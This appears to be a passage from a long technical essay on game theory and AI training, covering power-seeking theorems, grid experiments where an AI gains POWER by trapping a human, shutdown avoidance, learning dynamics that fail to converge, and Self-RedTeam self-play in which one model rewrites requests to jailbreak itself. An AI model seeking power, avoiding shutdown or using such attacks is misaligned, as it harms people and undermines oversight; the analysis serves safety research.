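Matching pennies illustrates the inequality. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, so c = 0. If both show heads, the matcher earns the maximum of 1. The other player loses 1 but could have won 1 by showing tails. Each player's POWER is therefore 1, and the sum is 2. If both choose heads or tails with equal probability, neither can expect more than 0 from any choice, and the sum is 0. The sum is higher when both show heads because the other player's mistake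 adds to it twice, once as the matcher's gain and once as the reward the other player could have won.

For two players with fixed rewards, the excess over c is exactly twice the exploitability. If J is the first player's expected payoff, the second player's is c − J, so

POWER₁ = max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π₂)

POWER₂ = c − min over π₂′ of J(π₁, π₂′)

The sum equals c plus the bracketed term in the earlier formula for exploitability, and exploitability is half that term. When both players show heads, exploitability is 1, so the sum exceeds c by 2.

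Stavrianos takes the theorem to suggest that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter, and that one agent then tends to gain it only at another's expense. But POWER becomes scarcer only if getting smarter brings the agents closer to equilibrium. Suppose the losing player in matching pennies switches to tails, its best response. The matcher is now losing and could win by switching too, so the sum of their POWER is still 2. The players can keep switching forever, like the learner that cycles through rock, paper and scissors, without the sum ever falling.

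The formula for a player's POWER also leaves out that player's own strategy. Playing better can reduce the others' POWER, but it can't increase the player's own unless the others change their strategies. The theorem therefore limits how much the players could jointly win, but it doesn't show that any of them will try to get more. One commenter found the result fairly obvious, since better play in a constant-sum game leaves less for everyone else. Turner replied that the result had been surprising because the sum had seemed likely to stay constant however the players behaved.

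At the opposite extreme, Stavrianos suspects that if all players have identical rewards, each has as much POWER as it could have in the best case. This isn't true of every equilibrium. When both players in the stag hunt hunt rabbits, neither can gain by switching to stag alone, but both would gain by switching together.

### Two agents on a grid

Agents need more than one move to gather resources or block each other. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, measured POWER in small grid worlds where a "human" and an "AI" move around. They trained the human to behave optimally for each of many reward functions while the AI moved at random. They then froze the human's policies and trained the AI against each of them.

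They had two reasons for the freeze. First, they considered it realistic, because a powerful AI would probably learn much faster than people do, as in the two-speed learning discussed earlier. Second, POWER would have no definite value without it. If both agents learned until they reached an equilibrium, their POWER would depend on which equilibrium they reached, as a driver's does at the one-lane bridge.

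The first experiment placed two agents, a human and an AI, on a grid of nine cells. They could share a cell, so there were 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. When the agents had identical rewards, they had the same POWER in every state. When their rewards were independent, the correlation between their POWER across states was about −0.5, so states that gave the AI more POWER tended to give the human less. The human had the most POWER when it was in the center and the AI was in a corner.

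To find out how much shared interest would remove the conflict, the experimenters gave the agents identical rewards with some probability and independent rewards otherwise. The correlation between the agents' POWER reached zero when the correlation between their rewards was about 0.2. That threshold depends on how they mixed the two cases, so it is not a general estimate of how closely an AI's goals must match ours.

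Harris and simonsdsuo then moved the agents to a maze with 31 cells and 961 joint states, keeping their rewards independent. They also tried a rule that the two could not occupy the same cell. The correlations in POWER were:

| Planning horizon | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule reduced the conflict when the agents had a short horizon, because both did better by keeping out of each other's way, but it made the conflict worse when they had a long one. The AI then had the most POWER where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and this advantage appeared fairly abruptly once γ rose above about 0.9. This result is the best evidence in these experiments that agents who plan far ahead can end up competing for position even when their goals are unrelated.

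However, several features of the setup favor conflict. Each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions, so even "independent" goals give the human and the AI preferences about where the other is. People may care much less about where a machine is if it leaves them alone. The human also never adapts to the trained AI. Harris and simonsdsuo calculate the human's POWER as the value of policies it learned next to a randomly moving partner, not the best it could now achieve. Finally, the correlations are calculated across states, all weighted equally, and don't measure whether the AI actually moves toward the states that hurt the human.

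### When the other players respond

All of these results assume that the other players' strategies are fixed. The single-agent theorems treat other players as part of the environment, which Littman called the solipsistic view. Stavrianos calculates a player's POWER against fixed strategies, and the grid experiments keep the human's policy fixed. But the symmetry argument compares different goals, and opponents who learn may behave differently depending on the agent's goal.

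Suppose that a guard in Pac-Man can block one of the two fruits. If the guard's reward is the exact opposite of Pac-Man's, it will learn to block whichever fruit he prefers. Survival then gets him only the other fruit, so he should choose the ghost unless he likes it less than both fruits. This reverses the count of the six assignments:

| What the guard does | Assignments that favor survival | Assignments that favor death |
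|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 |
| Always blocks the cherry | 3 | 3 |
| Blocks the fruit Pac-Man prefers | 2 | 4 |

The original argument fails because swapping two values now relabels the endings and also changes what the guard does, which changes the endings Pac-Man can reach. Turner's first idea for POWER with several players, mentioned in the discussion of Stavrianos's post, assumed that everyone else would work against whatever goal a player had. Turner decided this wasn't quite right, and the published definition instead holds the other players' strategies fixed.

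The guard matters less if Pac-Man has many options. If there are nine fruits and the guard can block only one, Pac-Man can still get his second-favorite fruit by surviving. He therefore does better by dying only if death by ghost ranks first or second among the ten endings, which happens in 20 percent of assignments, compared with 10 percent when there is no guard. An agent with far more options than its opponents can block is therefore likely to favor survival under most goals, whatever its opponents do.

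The count is also unaffected if the opponents can't tell which goal the agent has, because their behavior can't depend on it. This may be realistic for strangers who meet once, but it is much less realistic for systems that train together, since opponents who play many games against an agent adapt to its goal.

None of this contradicts Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, which we can apply to an entire training process, including the opponents. But whether that process is retargetable depends on how all the agents learn, so we can't determine it just by counting the possible outcomes. In the two-fruit example, the process is retargetable toward death.

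Opponents who respond can also make it worthwhile to give up an option. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race toward each other, and each must choose whether to swerve. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the driver choosing the row:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Go straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium, each driver swerves half the time. Swerving then earns ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2, and going straight earns ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, so neither driver can do better by changing. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other can either swerve and earn 1 or crash and earn 0. The other driver therefore swerves, and the one who threw away the wheel earns 4 instead of 2.

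That gain comes entirely from the other driver's response. If the other driver didn't notice and kept swerving half the time, the driver without a steering wheel would still earn 2. Against fixed opponents, losing an option can never help, because the best choice from a smaller set can't beat the best choice from a larger set that contains it. The same is true at the equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, since removing a player's options can't raise the amount that player can guarantee. Chicken is different because both drivers want to avoid a crash, so the driver without a steering wheel can threaten one.

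By Stavrianos's definition, the driver's POWER for this goal also rises from 2 to 4 once the other driver has responded. Having more options therefore does not always mean having more POWER. Turner acknowledged this kind of case in the discussion of the 2021 post, describing a player who bullies an opponent by being certain to tear off the steering wheel, but considered it out of scope for a project about competition over resources.

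Chicken thus casts doubt on the prediction that agents will keep their options open, but not on the broader worry that they will seek control. A system that learns to make irreversible threats could be at least as dangerous as one that gathers resources, and a test that measured only whether agents keep their options open would not detect it.

### Whether seeking power disempowers others

An agent that seeks power may not do so at others' expense or to a dangerous degree. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that defenders of instrumental convergence often conflate three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The first claim doesn't imply the others, because agents have several goals at once. For example, most people could use more money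 but wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it.

Thorstad makes three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorems. The first is that the theorems mainly support the claim that agents will avoid being shut down, which is much weaker than the claim that agents will try to disempower people. Thorstad cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

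The second objection is that the result depends on how finely the model divides up outcomes. Suppose designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent only counts sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If the network is large enough, the symmetry argument implies that most reward functions favor entering it, so designers have an easy fix for shutdown avoidance. If we instead expect a sensible agent to treat all those states as much the same, then the number of states was never a good guide to behavior.

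Third, Thorstad objects that how an agent would behave with rearranged values reveals little about how it will actually behave. A decent person who helps someone across the street is unlikely to rob them, even though there are many more ways to harm than to help, because upbringing doesn't assign values at random. Training doesn't either. This seems the most serious of the three objections for anyone trying to predict what training produces. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

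Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea. Tarsney defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one option lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to take it. But real choices usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what such agents will choose.

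Which of two options gives an agent more useful power can depend on how many outcomes the agent values. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 prefers the first option, because ruling out the bad outcome gives it an expected value of 1, while raising the probability of a good one gives it at most 5/6. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 prefers the second option, which gives it an expected value of 1/2 rather than 1/3.

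Power in Tarsney's sense also doesn't have to be scarce. If friends ordering a pizza would each go along with whatever toppings anyone else suggested, each of them has absolute power over the order. Tarsney thinks that power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but leaves open the question of when disempowering others becomes useful for most goals.

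Tarsney argues that the prediction of power-seeking is strongest for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. The prediction is weaker in a world of many powerful agents, where no agent can hope for that much control and trying to get it is risky. Competition among many evenly matched systems may therefore make power-seeking harder to predict from first principles, but a system that could win outright has a strong reason to try.

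## The case that without an optimum there is nothing to converge to

Anyone who predicts that training produces reward maximizers or power-seekers assumes that training converges. Game theorists who replace the single learner's optimum with a Nash equilibrium often assume that the players will eventually reach it. Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game*, argue that in general they won't. They see this as a defect of the equilibrium concept, where other theorists had blamed the learning rules, and propose treating whatever learning does as the outcome of the game.

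On this view, something counts as an outcome if play keeps returning to it, even after a small disturbance. Suppose two drivers each earn 1 if they keep to the same side of the road. Both tossing a coin to pick a side is an equilibrium, but if either driver starts to favor the left even slightly, the other does better by favoring it too, and soon both always keep left. So "both left" and "both right" count as outcomes, but tossing coins does not.

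Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, formalize the proposal by defining the meaning of a game as a function that takes a probability distribution over starting points and returns a distribution over the places where learning ends, which may be single points, loops or something more complicated. If each driver's initial probability of keeping left is a random number between 0 and 1, learning ends at "both left" half the time and "both right" half the time.

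On this view, "training converges to X" is incomplete until the speaker names the game, the learning rule and the likely starting points. X may also be a cycle of behaviors that the learner moves through. Someone who predicts that training will produce a power-seeking system would then have to say whether the system seeks power throughout the cycle or only during part of it.

### The replicator equation

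Papadimitriou and Piliouras mostly study one learning rule, the replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. If a player uses action a with probability x(a), and the others currently play σ, then

dx(a)/dt = x(a) [ u(a, σ) − u(x, σ) ]

An action's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the player's average. The right-hand side is the same as in the earlier policy-gradient formula, but here it changes the action's probability directly instead of its score.

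Suppose a policy learns rock-paper-scissors against its current copy, so that its average payoff is always zero. Writing r, p and s for the shares of rock, paper and scissors, the equation becomes

dr/dt = r (s − p)

dp/dt = p (r − s)

ds/dt = s (p − r)

If the starting mix is half rock and a quarter each of paper and scissors, paper grows and scissors shrinks. Once paper is more common than scissors, rock declines, which lets scissors recover, and the cycle continues.

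The policy circles forever without settling. The logarithm of r changes at the rate s − p, that of p at r − s, and that of s at p − r. These rates add up to zero, so the product r × p × s stays at its starting value of ½ × ¼ × ¼ = 1/32. The uniform mix has a product of 1/27, so the policy can never reach that mix.

The learner's average policy over time is unexploitable, although its current policy is always exploitable. After one full lap, r is back where it began, so s − p must have averaged zero over the lap, which means paper and scissors have the same average share. The same argument applies to the other pairs, so each move averages exactly a third.

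Computers train in steps, which makes things worse. The step-by-step version of the replicator equation, multiplicative weights, multiplies each share by a factor that depends on its payoff, and then rescales:

new x(a) = x(a) e^(η u(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ x(b) e^(η u(b))

Here η is the step size. The three payoffs sum to zero, so the three exponentials multiply to 1, and each step divides the product of the shares by Z³. Because the exponential function curves upward, Z is greater than 1 everywhere except at the uniform mix. The product therefore shrinks at every step, and the policy spirals outward. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. From the same starting mix, one step with η = 1 cuts the product by about 4.6 percent, and one with η = 0.1 cuts it by about 0.05 percent. Eventually the learner plays one move almost exclusively for a long stretch, then switches to the move that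 beats it.

When two players have two actions each, the replicator equation leads to a point or to a loop, the simplest way to fail to settle. Larger games can be chaotic, meaning that tiny initial differences grow until long-range forecasts are useless. Sanders, Farmer and Galla, in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016), suggest that complex behavior away from equilibrium may be the norm in complicated games with many players, at least for the type of learning they study. In *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* (2018), Papadimitriou and Piliouras use a theorem by Charles Conley to describe where such systems end up. Roughly, every system ends up in regions where, from any point, it could return to that point with the help of arbitrarily small nudges. This gives some information about where a chaotic learner goes, though the regions can be very large.

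### Six steps in Shapley's game

In 1964 Shapley published a game that, unlike rock-paper-scissors, isn't zero-sum, and where learners can do better by cycling than they would at equilibrium.

Suppose two clothing firms each choose red, green or blue. The copier earns 1 if both choose the same color. The trendsetter earns 1 by being one color ahead, with green against red, blue against green, or red against blue. All other payoffs are 0. If the firms start with the same color and take turns improving, they go through six combinations:

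| Step | Copier | Trendsetter | Copier earns | Trendsetter earns | Who switches next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Red | 1 | 0 | Trendsetter, to green |
| 2 | Red | Green | 0 | 1 | Copier, to green |
| 3 | Green | Green | 1 | 0 | Trendsetter, to blue |
| 4 | Green | Blue | 0 | 1 | Copier, to blue |
| 5 | Blue | Blue | 1 | 0 | Trendsetter, to red |
| 6 | Blue | Red | 0 | 1 | Copier, to red |

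The sixth switch leads back to the first row. In the other three combinations neither firm earns anything, and either can gain by switching into the loop. Theorists use the term "sink equilibrium" for a set of outcomes that players can enter this way but not leave.

The only Nash equilibrium is for both firms to choose colors uniformly at random, which earns each of them 1/3. Under the replicator equation, small disturbances to this equilibrium generally grow. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) prove in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* that the six-step loop is an attractor, so play that starts near the loop approaches it. If the firms spend equal time on each step, they each earn 1/2, so learners that never settle may still earn more than they would at equilibrium.

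### Cycles in trained networks

Neural networks can cycle too. In *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020) used a standard policy-gradient method to train networks on a ten-round version of rock-paper-scissors in which players remember the last three rounds. They saved 100 checkpoints of each policy over 12,800 games and played the checkpoints against one another. If training had produced steady progress, each checkpoint would have beaten all the earlier ones.

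| Opponents during training | What the checkpoints did |
|---|---|
| The current copy only | Beat their immediate predecessors, but alternately won and lost against more distant checkpoints |
| All past copies, equally often | Beat most earlier checkpoints |
| The more recent half of past copies | Often lost to copies just too old to be included |
| All past copies, with more weight on recent ones | Cycled |
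| A mix recalculated from an equilibrium among stored policies | Improved at first, but from about the 37th on lost to checkpoints 20 to 26 |

This is what the theory predicts, since playing against the whole history is a way of playing against the average. However, Hernandez and colleagues chose a game that is prone to cycles, and they report only a single run of each method, which they describe as representative. The experiment therefore shows that cycling can happen in neural networks, but it doesn't show that cycling is usual.

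They also compared whole sets of checkpoints, using the best mix of policies from each set. By this measure, the set from simple self-play ended up about as strong as the others. A learner that cycles can produce a strong set of policies even if its latest policy is easy to beat. If a developer tests only the latest checkpoint, the result depends on where in the cycle training stopped.

### What a learner would need to know

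A better-designed rule would not necessarily reach equilibrium either. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, prove that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule can guarantee stable convergence to equilibrium, even in games with only one equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustments can depend on that player's own payoffs and on what everyone is currently doing, but not on the other players' payoffs. Independent learning usually fits this description, because each system receives only its own reward.

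One of their examples has three players in a ring, each choosing heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. The argument runs as follows:

1. If every successful mismatch pays 1, the only equilibrium is for all three to play heads half the time.
2. Now raise player 3's reward for showing heads against tails to about 1.04. At the new equilibrium, player 1 plays heads 51 percent of the time, because that is what makes player 3 indifferent. The other two stay at 50 percent.
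3. A rule that converges to equilibrium must come to rest there. In the new game, then, player 1 stays at 51 percent when the others are at 50.
4. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule moves player 1 the same way in both. In the original game, too, player 1 stays at 51 percent and doesn't return to 50.
5. The same goes for the other players, so nobody corrects their own drift. It follows that the rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink add up to zero, which means they can't all shrink.

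The difficulty is that in a mixed equilibrium, a player's probabilities depend on someone else's payoffs, which an uncoupled learner never sees.

A learner might still stay near an equilibrium without converging to it, as happens under the replicator equation in rock-paper-scissors. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) examines which equilibria allow this. In its two illustrations, play circles the mixed equilibrium if no other outcome is better for both players, and moves away if there is such an outcome. Shapley's game fits the second case, since both firms can earn more than the 1/3 they each get at equilibrium.

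### An obstacle that more information doesn't remove

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) shows that even when players know everything about a game, including one another's payoffs, they aren't always guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium. The paper uses a game in which two players have three strategies each and the equilibria form a closed loop in the space of possible strategies.

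Suppose a rule moved the players steadily toward this loop of equilibria from every starting point. It would continuously squeeze the whole space of strategies into a thin tube around the loop. This is impossible because the space is solid, the tube forms a ring with a hole in the middle, and continuous squeezing of this kind can't create a hole. For the same reason, you can't shrink a rubber disk onto its rim without tearing it. So under any continuous rule, play from some starting points fails to converge to the equilibria.

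Milionis and colleagues extend the result to approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies. With payoffs scaled to between 0 and 1, the set of approximate equilibria still has a hole when ε is 0.09, but the hole closes before ε reaches 0.12. The extended result also covers a range of games with slightly different payoffs, so it doesn't depend on exact payoff values.

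The 0.09 result means that no learning rule can have all the approximate equilibria, and nothing else, as the places where play can end up. It doesn't mean that learners must stay at least 0.09 away from equilibrium, since in most of those slightly different games some rule converges to an exact equilibrium.

The exact theorem also relies on a strict definition of convergence. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis and colleagues, 2023) requires some quantity that falls whenever play is away from equilibrium and has the same value at all connected equilibria. Biggar and colleagues point out that without the second condition, the simple rule of choosing one equilibrium and heading straight for it works even in the game with the loop.

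### Convergence at too high a price

That rule always works if the game is nondegenerate, which roughly means that its payoffs contain no numerical coincidences. Almost all games are nondegenerate, though the game with the loop is an exception. But the players have to find an equilibrium before they can move toward it.

Biggar and colleagues prove that rules of this kind cannot avoid this computational difficulty. A single step of the rule points toward an equilibrium, and they give a fast method for finding any equilibrium on a given line. If the step were easy to compute, finding an equilibrium would be easy too, and so would every other problem in PPAD, the class of hard problems mentioned earlier. They also construct a more elaborate rule that moves toward different equilibria from different regions, and show that it would have similarly implausible consequences if its steps were easy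 to compute.

Biggar and colleagues conjecture that this holds generally: unless every problem in PPAD is easy, no rule that converges in all games has steps that are easy to compute. The conjecture is hard to prove because it allows a rule to take an astronomical number of steps, and a rule with easy steps could converge too slowly to help solve hard problems. They prove a weaker version for rules that come with an easily computed measure of progress, under a somewhat different assumption about hard problems. They also show that a common proof technique, which treats the rule as a black box and queries it for steps, is unlikely to settle the general case. They left the conjecture open in February 2026.

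### How far the theorems reach

Real training breaks several of the theorems' assumptions. For example, the theorems assume deterministic rules, but reinforcement learning samples actions at random, and randomness can help convergence a great deal. Milionis and colleagues note that players who keep jumping to random strategies will eventually land near an equilibrium, although this may take exponentially long. They also credit Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (2006) with an uncoupled random rule that converges to approximate equilibria.

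The theorems also mostly assume that the next step depends only on the current strategies, but many training methods keep a record of past updates or opponents. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) shows that for any given mixed equilibrium, some rule with this kind of memory can stabilize it, but every such rule fails in some other game. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes pairs of games for which no single rule can be stable at both games' mixed equilibria.

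More importantly, one hard game is enough to prove an impossibility theorem, and most games may be easier. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, consider games in which no player is ever indifferent between two actions and at least one equilibrium involves no randomizing. They study a rule under which each player, in each round, either switches to a best response or, by chance, keeps its current action. This rule is uncoupled, and it reaches an equilibrium in all but a small fraction of these games. With a fixed number of actions per player, that fraction shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows.

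This result doesn't contradict the finding that chaos is common in games with many players, because the two concern different learning rules. Johnston and colleagues also leave out games whose only equilibria are mixed, such as rock-paper-scissors, and they don't say how long convergence takes. Together, the theorems disprove the general claim that players always reach equilibrium eventually, but they leave open whether a particular training method will reach it in a particular game.

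### What no-regret learning guarantees

Some rules come with a guarantee that holds in every game. A learner has no regret if, in the long run, its average payoff is at least as high as it would have been from always playing the best single action in hindsight. Multiplicative weights comes close to this against any opponents, including ones that adapt. With n actions, payoffs between −1 and 1, and a fixed step size η, a standard bound says that average regret after T rounds is at most

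(ln n)/(ηT) + η/2

In rock-paper-scissors with η = 0.1, this is about 0.06 after 1,000 rounds.

If no player has regret, the long-run record of their joint play forms a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over combinations of actions in which no player would do better, on average, by committing in advance to one action. The loop in Shapley's game is an example. If the firms spend equal time on each step, each earns 1/2, but would earn 1/3 by always choosing the same color.

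Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules can even reach correlated equilibria, in which players also have no reason to switch whenever a particular action comes up. They find it interesting that uncoupled learners can reach an equilibrium based on coordination but can't be sure of reaching one without it. Papadimitriou and Piliouras are less impressed, because these guarantees describe only average play and not what the players are doing at any given time.

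The guarantee is also weak enough to allow plainly bad behavior. Suppose our two drivers also choose whether to wear a seat belt, and wearing one is worth an extra 0.1 whatever the other driver does. Driving without a belt is then strictly dominated, because wearing one is always better. Suppose both drivers keep left on half of all days and right on the other half, always together and never with a belt. They each earn 1 a day. A driver who committed to keeping left with a belt would earn only 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, because the other driver would be on the wrong side half the time. So this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though both drivers choose a strictly dominated action every day.

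Some learning rules can do better than the guarantee. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of belted to unbelted driving on the same side grows exponentially at a rate of 0.1 whatever else happens, which is about 150-fold over 50 units of time. Unbelted driving therefore dies out even if the choice of side never settles.

Some predictions are still possible without convergence. If gathering resources earned a learner more than some alternative whatever the others did, the alternative would die out under the replicator equation. But that condition is demanding, and it fails in Chicken, for example, where the better action depends on what the other driver does.

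### Zero-sum and potential games

Defenders of equilibrium can reply that the worst examples come from general-sum games. In two-player zero-sum games, the average policies approach minimax play if neither player has regret. The exploitability of the average policies is exactly half the sum of the two players' regrets, because the payoffs they earned cancel. By the bound above, the average policy in rock-paper-scissors has an exploitability of at most about 0.06 after 1,000 rounds.

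To use the average policy, a developer has to keep the old policies and pick one at random for each game. Averaging the networks' weights doesn't give the same behavior. Other methods, including regularized self-play, change the learning rule so that the current policy itself approaches equilibrium.

Potential games escape cycling altogether. In these games there is a single quantity, the potential, that rises or falls by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes action. In a common-payoff game, the potential is the shared reward. But players in a potential game can also disagree about which outcome is best, as at the one-lane bridge:

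| | Other goes | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Potential 0 | Potential 1 |
| Wait | Potential 1 | Potential −1 |

If both cars are waiting and one goes, that car's payoff rises from 0 to 2, and the potential rises from −1 to 1. Under the replicator equation the potential never falls, so once it has risen, play can't return to where it was before. Two separate learners almost always end up with one car going and the other waiting.

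A single policy that plays both drivers, and can't tell which one it is, does worse than two separate learners. It always gives both cars the same probability of going, and that probability settles at 2/3. Each car then earns 2/3 on average, less than even the waiting car earns once those learners have settled.

Johnston and colleagues show that potential games are extremely rare among the many-player games they study. But developers don't choose games at random, and whenever they train a team on a shared reward, the game is a potential game. They have less control over what happens when systems with different owners bargain or compete.

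Even when learning maximizes a potential, so that the learners together behave like a single optimizer, the potential may not be anything the players want. The Prisoner's Dilemma is also a potential game, but neither suspect has the goal of maximizing its potential. When both suspects lie, they serve four years in total. If one switches to confessing, the potential rises by 1 and the total rises to nine years. If the other then confesses too, the potential rises by 1 again and the total rises to 14 years.

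## The case for predicting from equilibria

Learning does approach equilibrium in some games, and developers can often choose which game their systems train on. Several safety proposals rest on this. They design a game whose equilibria have a desirable property and then train systems to play it. An equilibrium supports a prediction about the trained system only if three things are true:

1. Training gets close to an equilibrium.
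2. Every equilibrium that training might reach has the predicted property.
3. The property survives small errors, since training stops short of an exact equilibrium.

One good equilibrium isn't enough to guarantee a good outcome. In a stag hunt, the hunters may settle for rabbits, which is also an equilibrium. Small departures from a best response matter too, because a trading system that can earn 100 honestly or 99.9 by fraud loses only 0.1 by choosing fraud.

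### Same payoff, different behavior

In two-player zero-sum games, every equilibrium gives the players the same payoffs. To see why, suppose that (π₁, π₂) and (π₁′, π₂′) are both equilibria, and let J be the first player's expected payoff. At each equilibrium, the first player can't raise J by switching and the second player can't lower it, so

J(π₁′, π₂) ≤ J(π₁, π₂) ≤ J(π₁, π₂′) ≤ J(π₁′, π₂′) ≤ J(π₁′, π₂)

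The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all of these payoffs are equal. It also follows that π₁ and π₂′ form an equilibrium together, a property game theorists call interchangeability. Two policies from separate training runs can therefore be paired without either doing worse than at its own equilibrium, unlike drivers who have learned to keep to different sides of the road.

However, equal payoffs don't imply equal behavior. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player can show rock either gently or by smashing the table, and smashing the table doesn't affect the score. Some equilibrium policies smash it every time they play rock, and others never do. Likewise, if gathering resources doesn't affect who wins, some equilibria will include it and others won't. To predict behavior from equilibria alone, we need a game whose scoring penalizes the alternatives.

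### An attacker and a defender in one model

Liu, Jiang and colleagues build such a game for safety training in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2026). Their method, Self-RedTeam, has one language model play both attacker and defender. The model first rewrites a harmful or harmless request to provoke a bad reply, then answers the rewritten request as the defender. A separate judge model scores the exchange.

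In the idealized game, an unsafe reply scores −1, a plain refusal scores 0, and any other safe reply scores between 0 and 1. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. The theorem is that if the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to any prompt scores as safe. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt.
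2. An attacker who always sent that prompt would hold the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium payoff is −1.
3. A defender who refused every request would earn at least 0.
4. The defender could therefore gain by switching to refusal, so this was not an equilibrium.

The conclusion also covers prompts that the equilibrium attacker never sends, because the attacker could always start sending them. But "safe" here means safe according to the judge, so a defender at equilibrium can still cause any kind of harm that the judge fails to detect.

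The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt, while language models usually choose their words partly at random. With random replies, the same steps show only that the *average* score on each prompt is at least 0. For example, suppose the attacker always sends a prompt to which the best reply is a refusal. On some other prompt, the defender gives an excellent answer worth +1 half the time and an unsafe answer worth −1 the other half. The average there is 0, so the attacker gains nothing by sending that prompt, and the defender loses nothing because it never comes up. This is therefore an equilibrium, even though the defender would answer that prompt unsafely half the time.

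Small errors weaken the result gradually. If neither player can gain more than ε by switching, the average score on every prompt is at least −2ε. When a refusal is the best safe reply, the chance of an unsafe reply is at most 2ε, or 2 percent for ε = 0.01. That may be tolerable for a single request, but an attacker with a hundred independent tries could have an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

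### What the appendix leaves open

Liu and colleagues state in their appendix that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training converges to one. They also address a mismatch between the theorem, which assumes a zero-sum game, and the training, which adds rewards that break the zero-sum structure. Both roles receive extra reward for following a set format, and the attacker is also rewarded for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless.

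The appendix treats them as rules about which policies the players may use, and the extra rewards as penalties for breaking those rules. If the penalties are large enough, the solution should be close to an equilibrium of the game with strict rules, and Liu and colleagues argue that the theorem applies unchanged to that game.

That last step has a gap. One of the rules forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests, so the proof can't use the defender in step 3, who refuses everything. It would need a different fallback, such as a defender who refuses harmful requests and safely answers harmless ones. Such a policy may well exist, but it has to tell the two kinds apart even when the attacker disguises them, so the premise is stronger than "the model can always refuse." The appendix's argument also doesn't cover the training penalty for drifting from the starting point or the ordinary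 conversation data that training can mix in.

### Five models and 14 benchmarks

Liu and colleagues trained five models and tested them on 14 benchmarks, of which 11 use fixed prompts and three use automated attackers that adapt to the model. These are the rates of unsafe replies on two of the fixed sets of adversarial prompts:

| Model | WildGuardTest, before | After | WildJailbreak, before | After |
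|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36.5% | 24.5% | 86.6% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.3% | 17.9% | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.9% | 8.0% | 74.2% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 9.4% | 67.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety training removed | 47.8% | 13.8% | 99.1% | 24.0% |

The adaptive attackers also succeeded less often against all three Qwen models, although the most successful of them still beat the 14B model in 66 percent of cases, down from 76. Training against a changing attacker worked better than training on fixed attacks, which left 50.5 percent of the 14B model's replies on WildJailbreak unsafe. The Llama model without prior safety training became much safer, but it answered fewer harmless requests that look harmful, falling from 99.2 to 80.6 percent.

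These experiments didn't measure convergence. Liu and colleagues report that almost all of the defender's replies became harmless against the attacker it trained with, but a defender can do that well against one attacker and still be easy for another to beat. The results suggest that training stopped well short of equilibrium. If the theorem's premises held and training had converged, the judge would have found no unsafe replies, yet it rated 37.2 percent of the 14B model's replies on WildJailbreak unsafe. Self-play made these models safer, but the theorem doesn't explain by how much. *GPT-Red* (2026) applies self-play on a larger scale, against a varied collection of defenders, but this doesn't settle how exploitable such systems remain.

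### Debate

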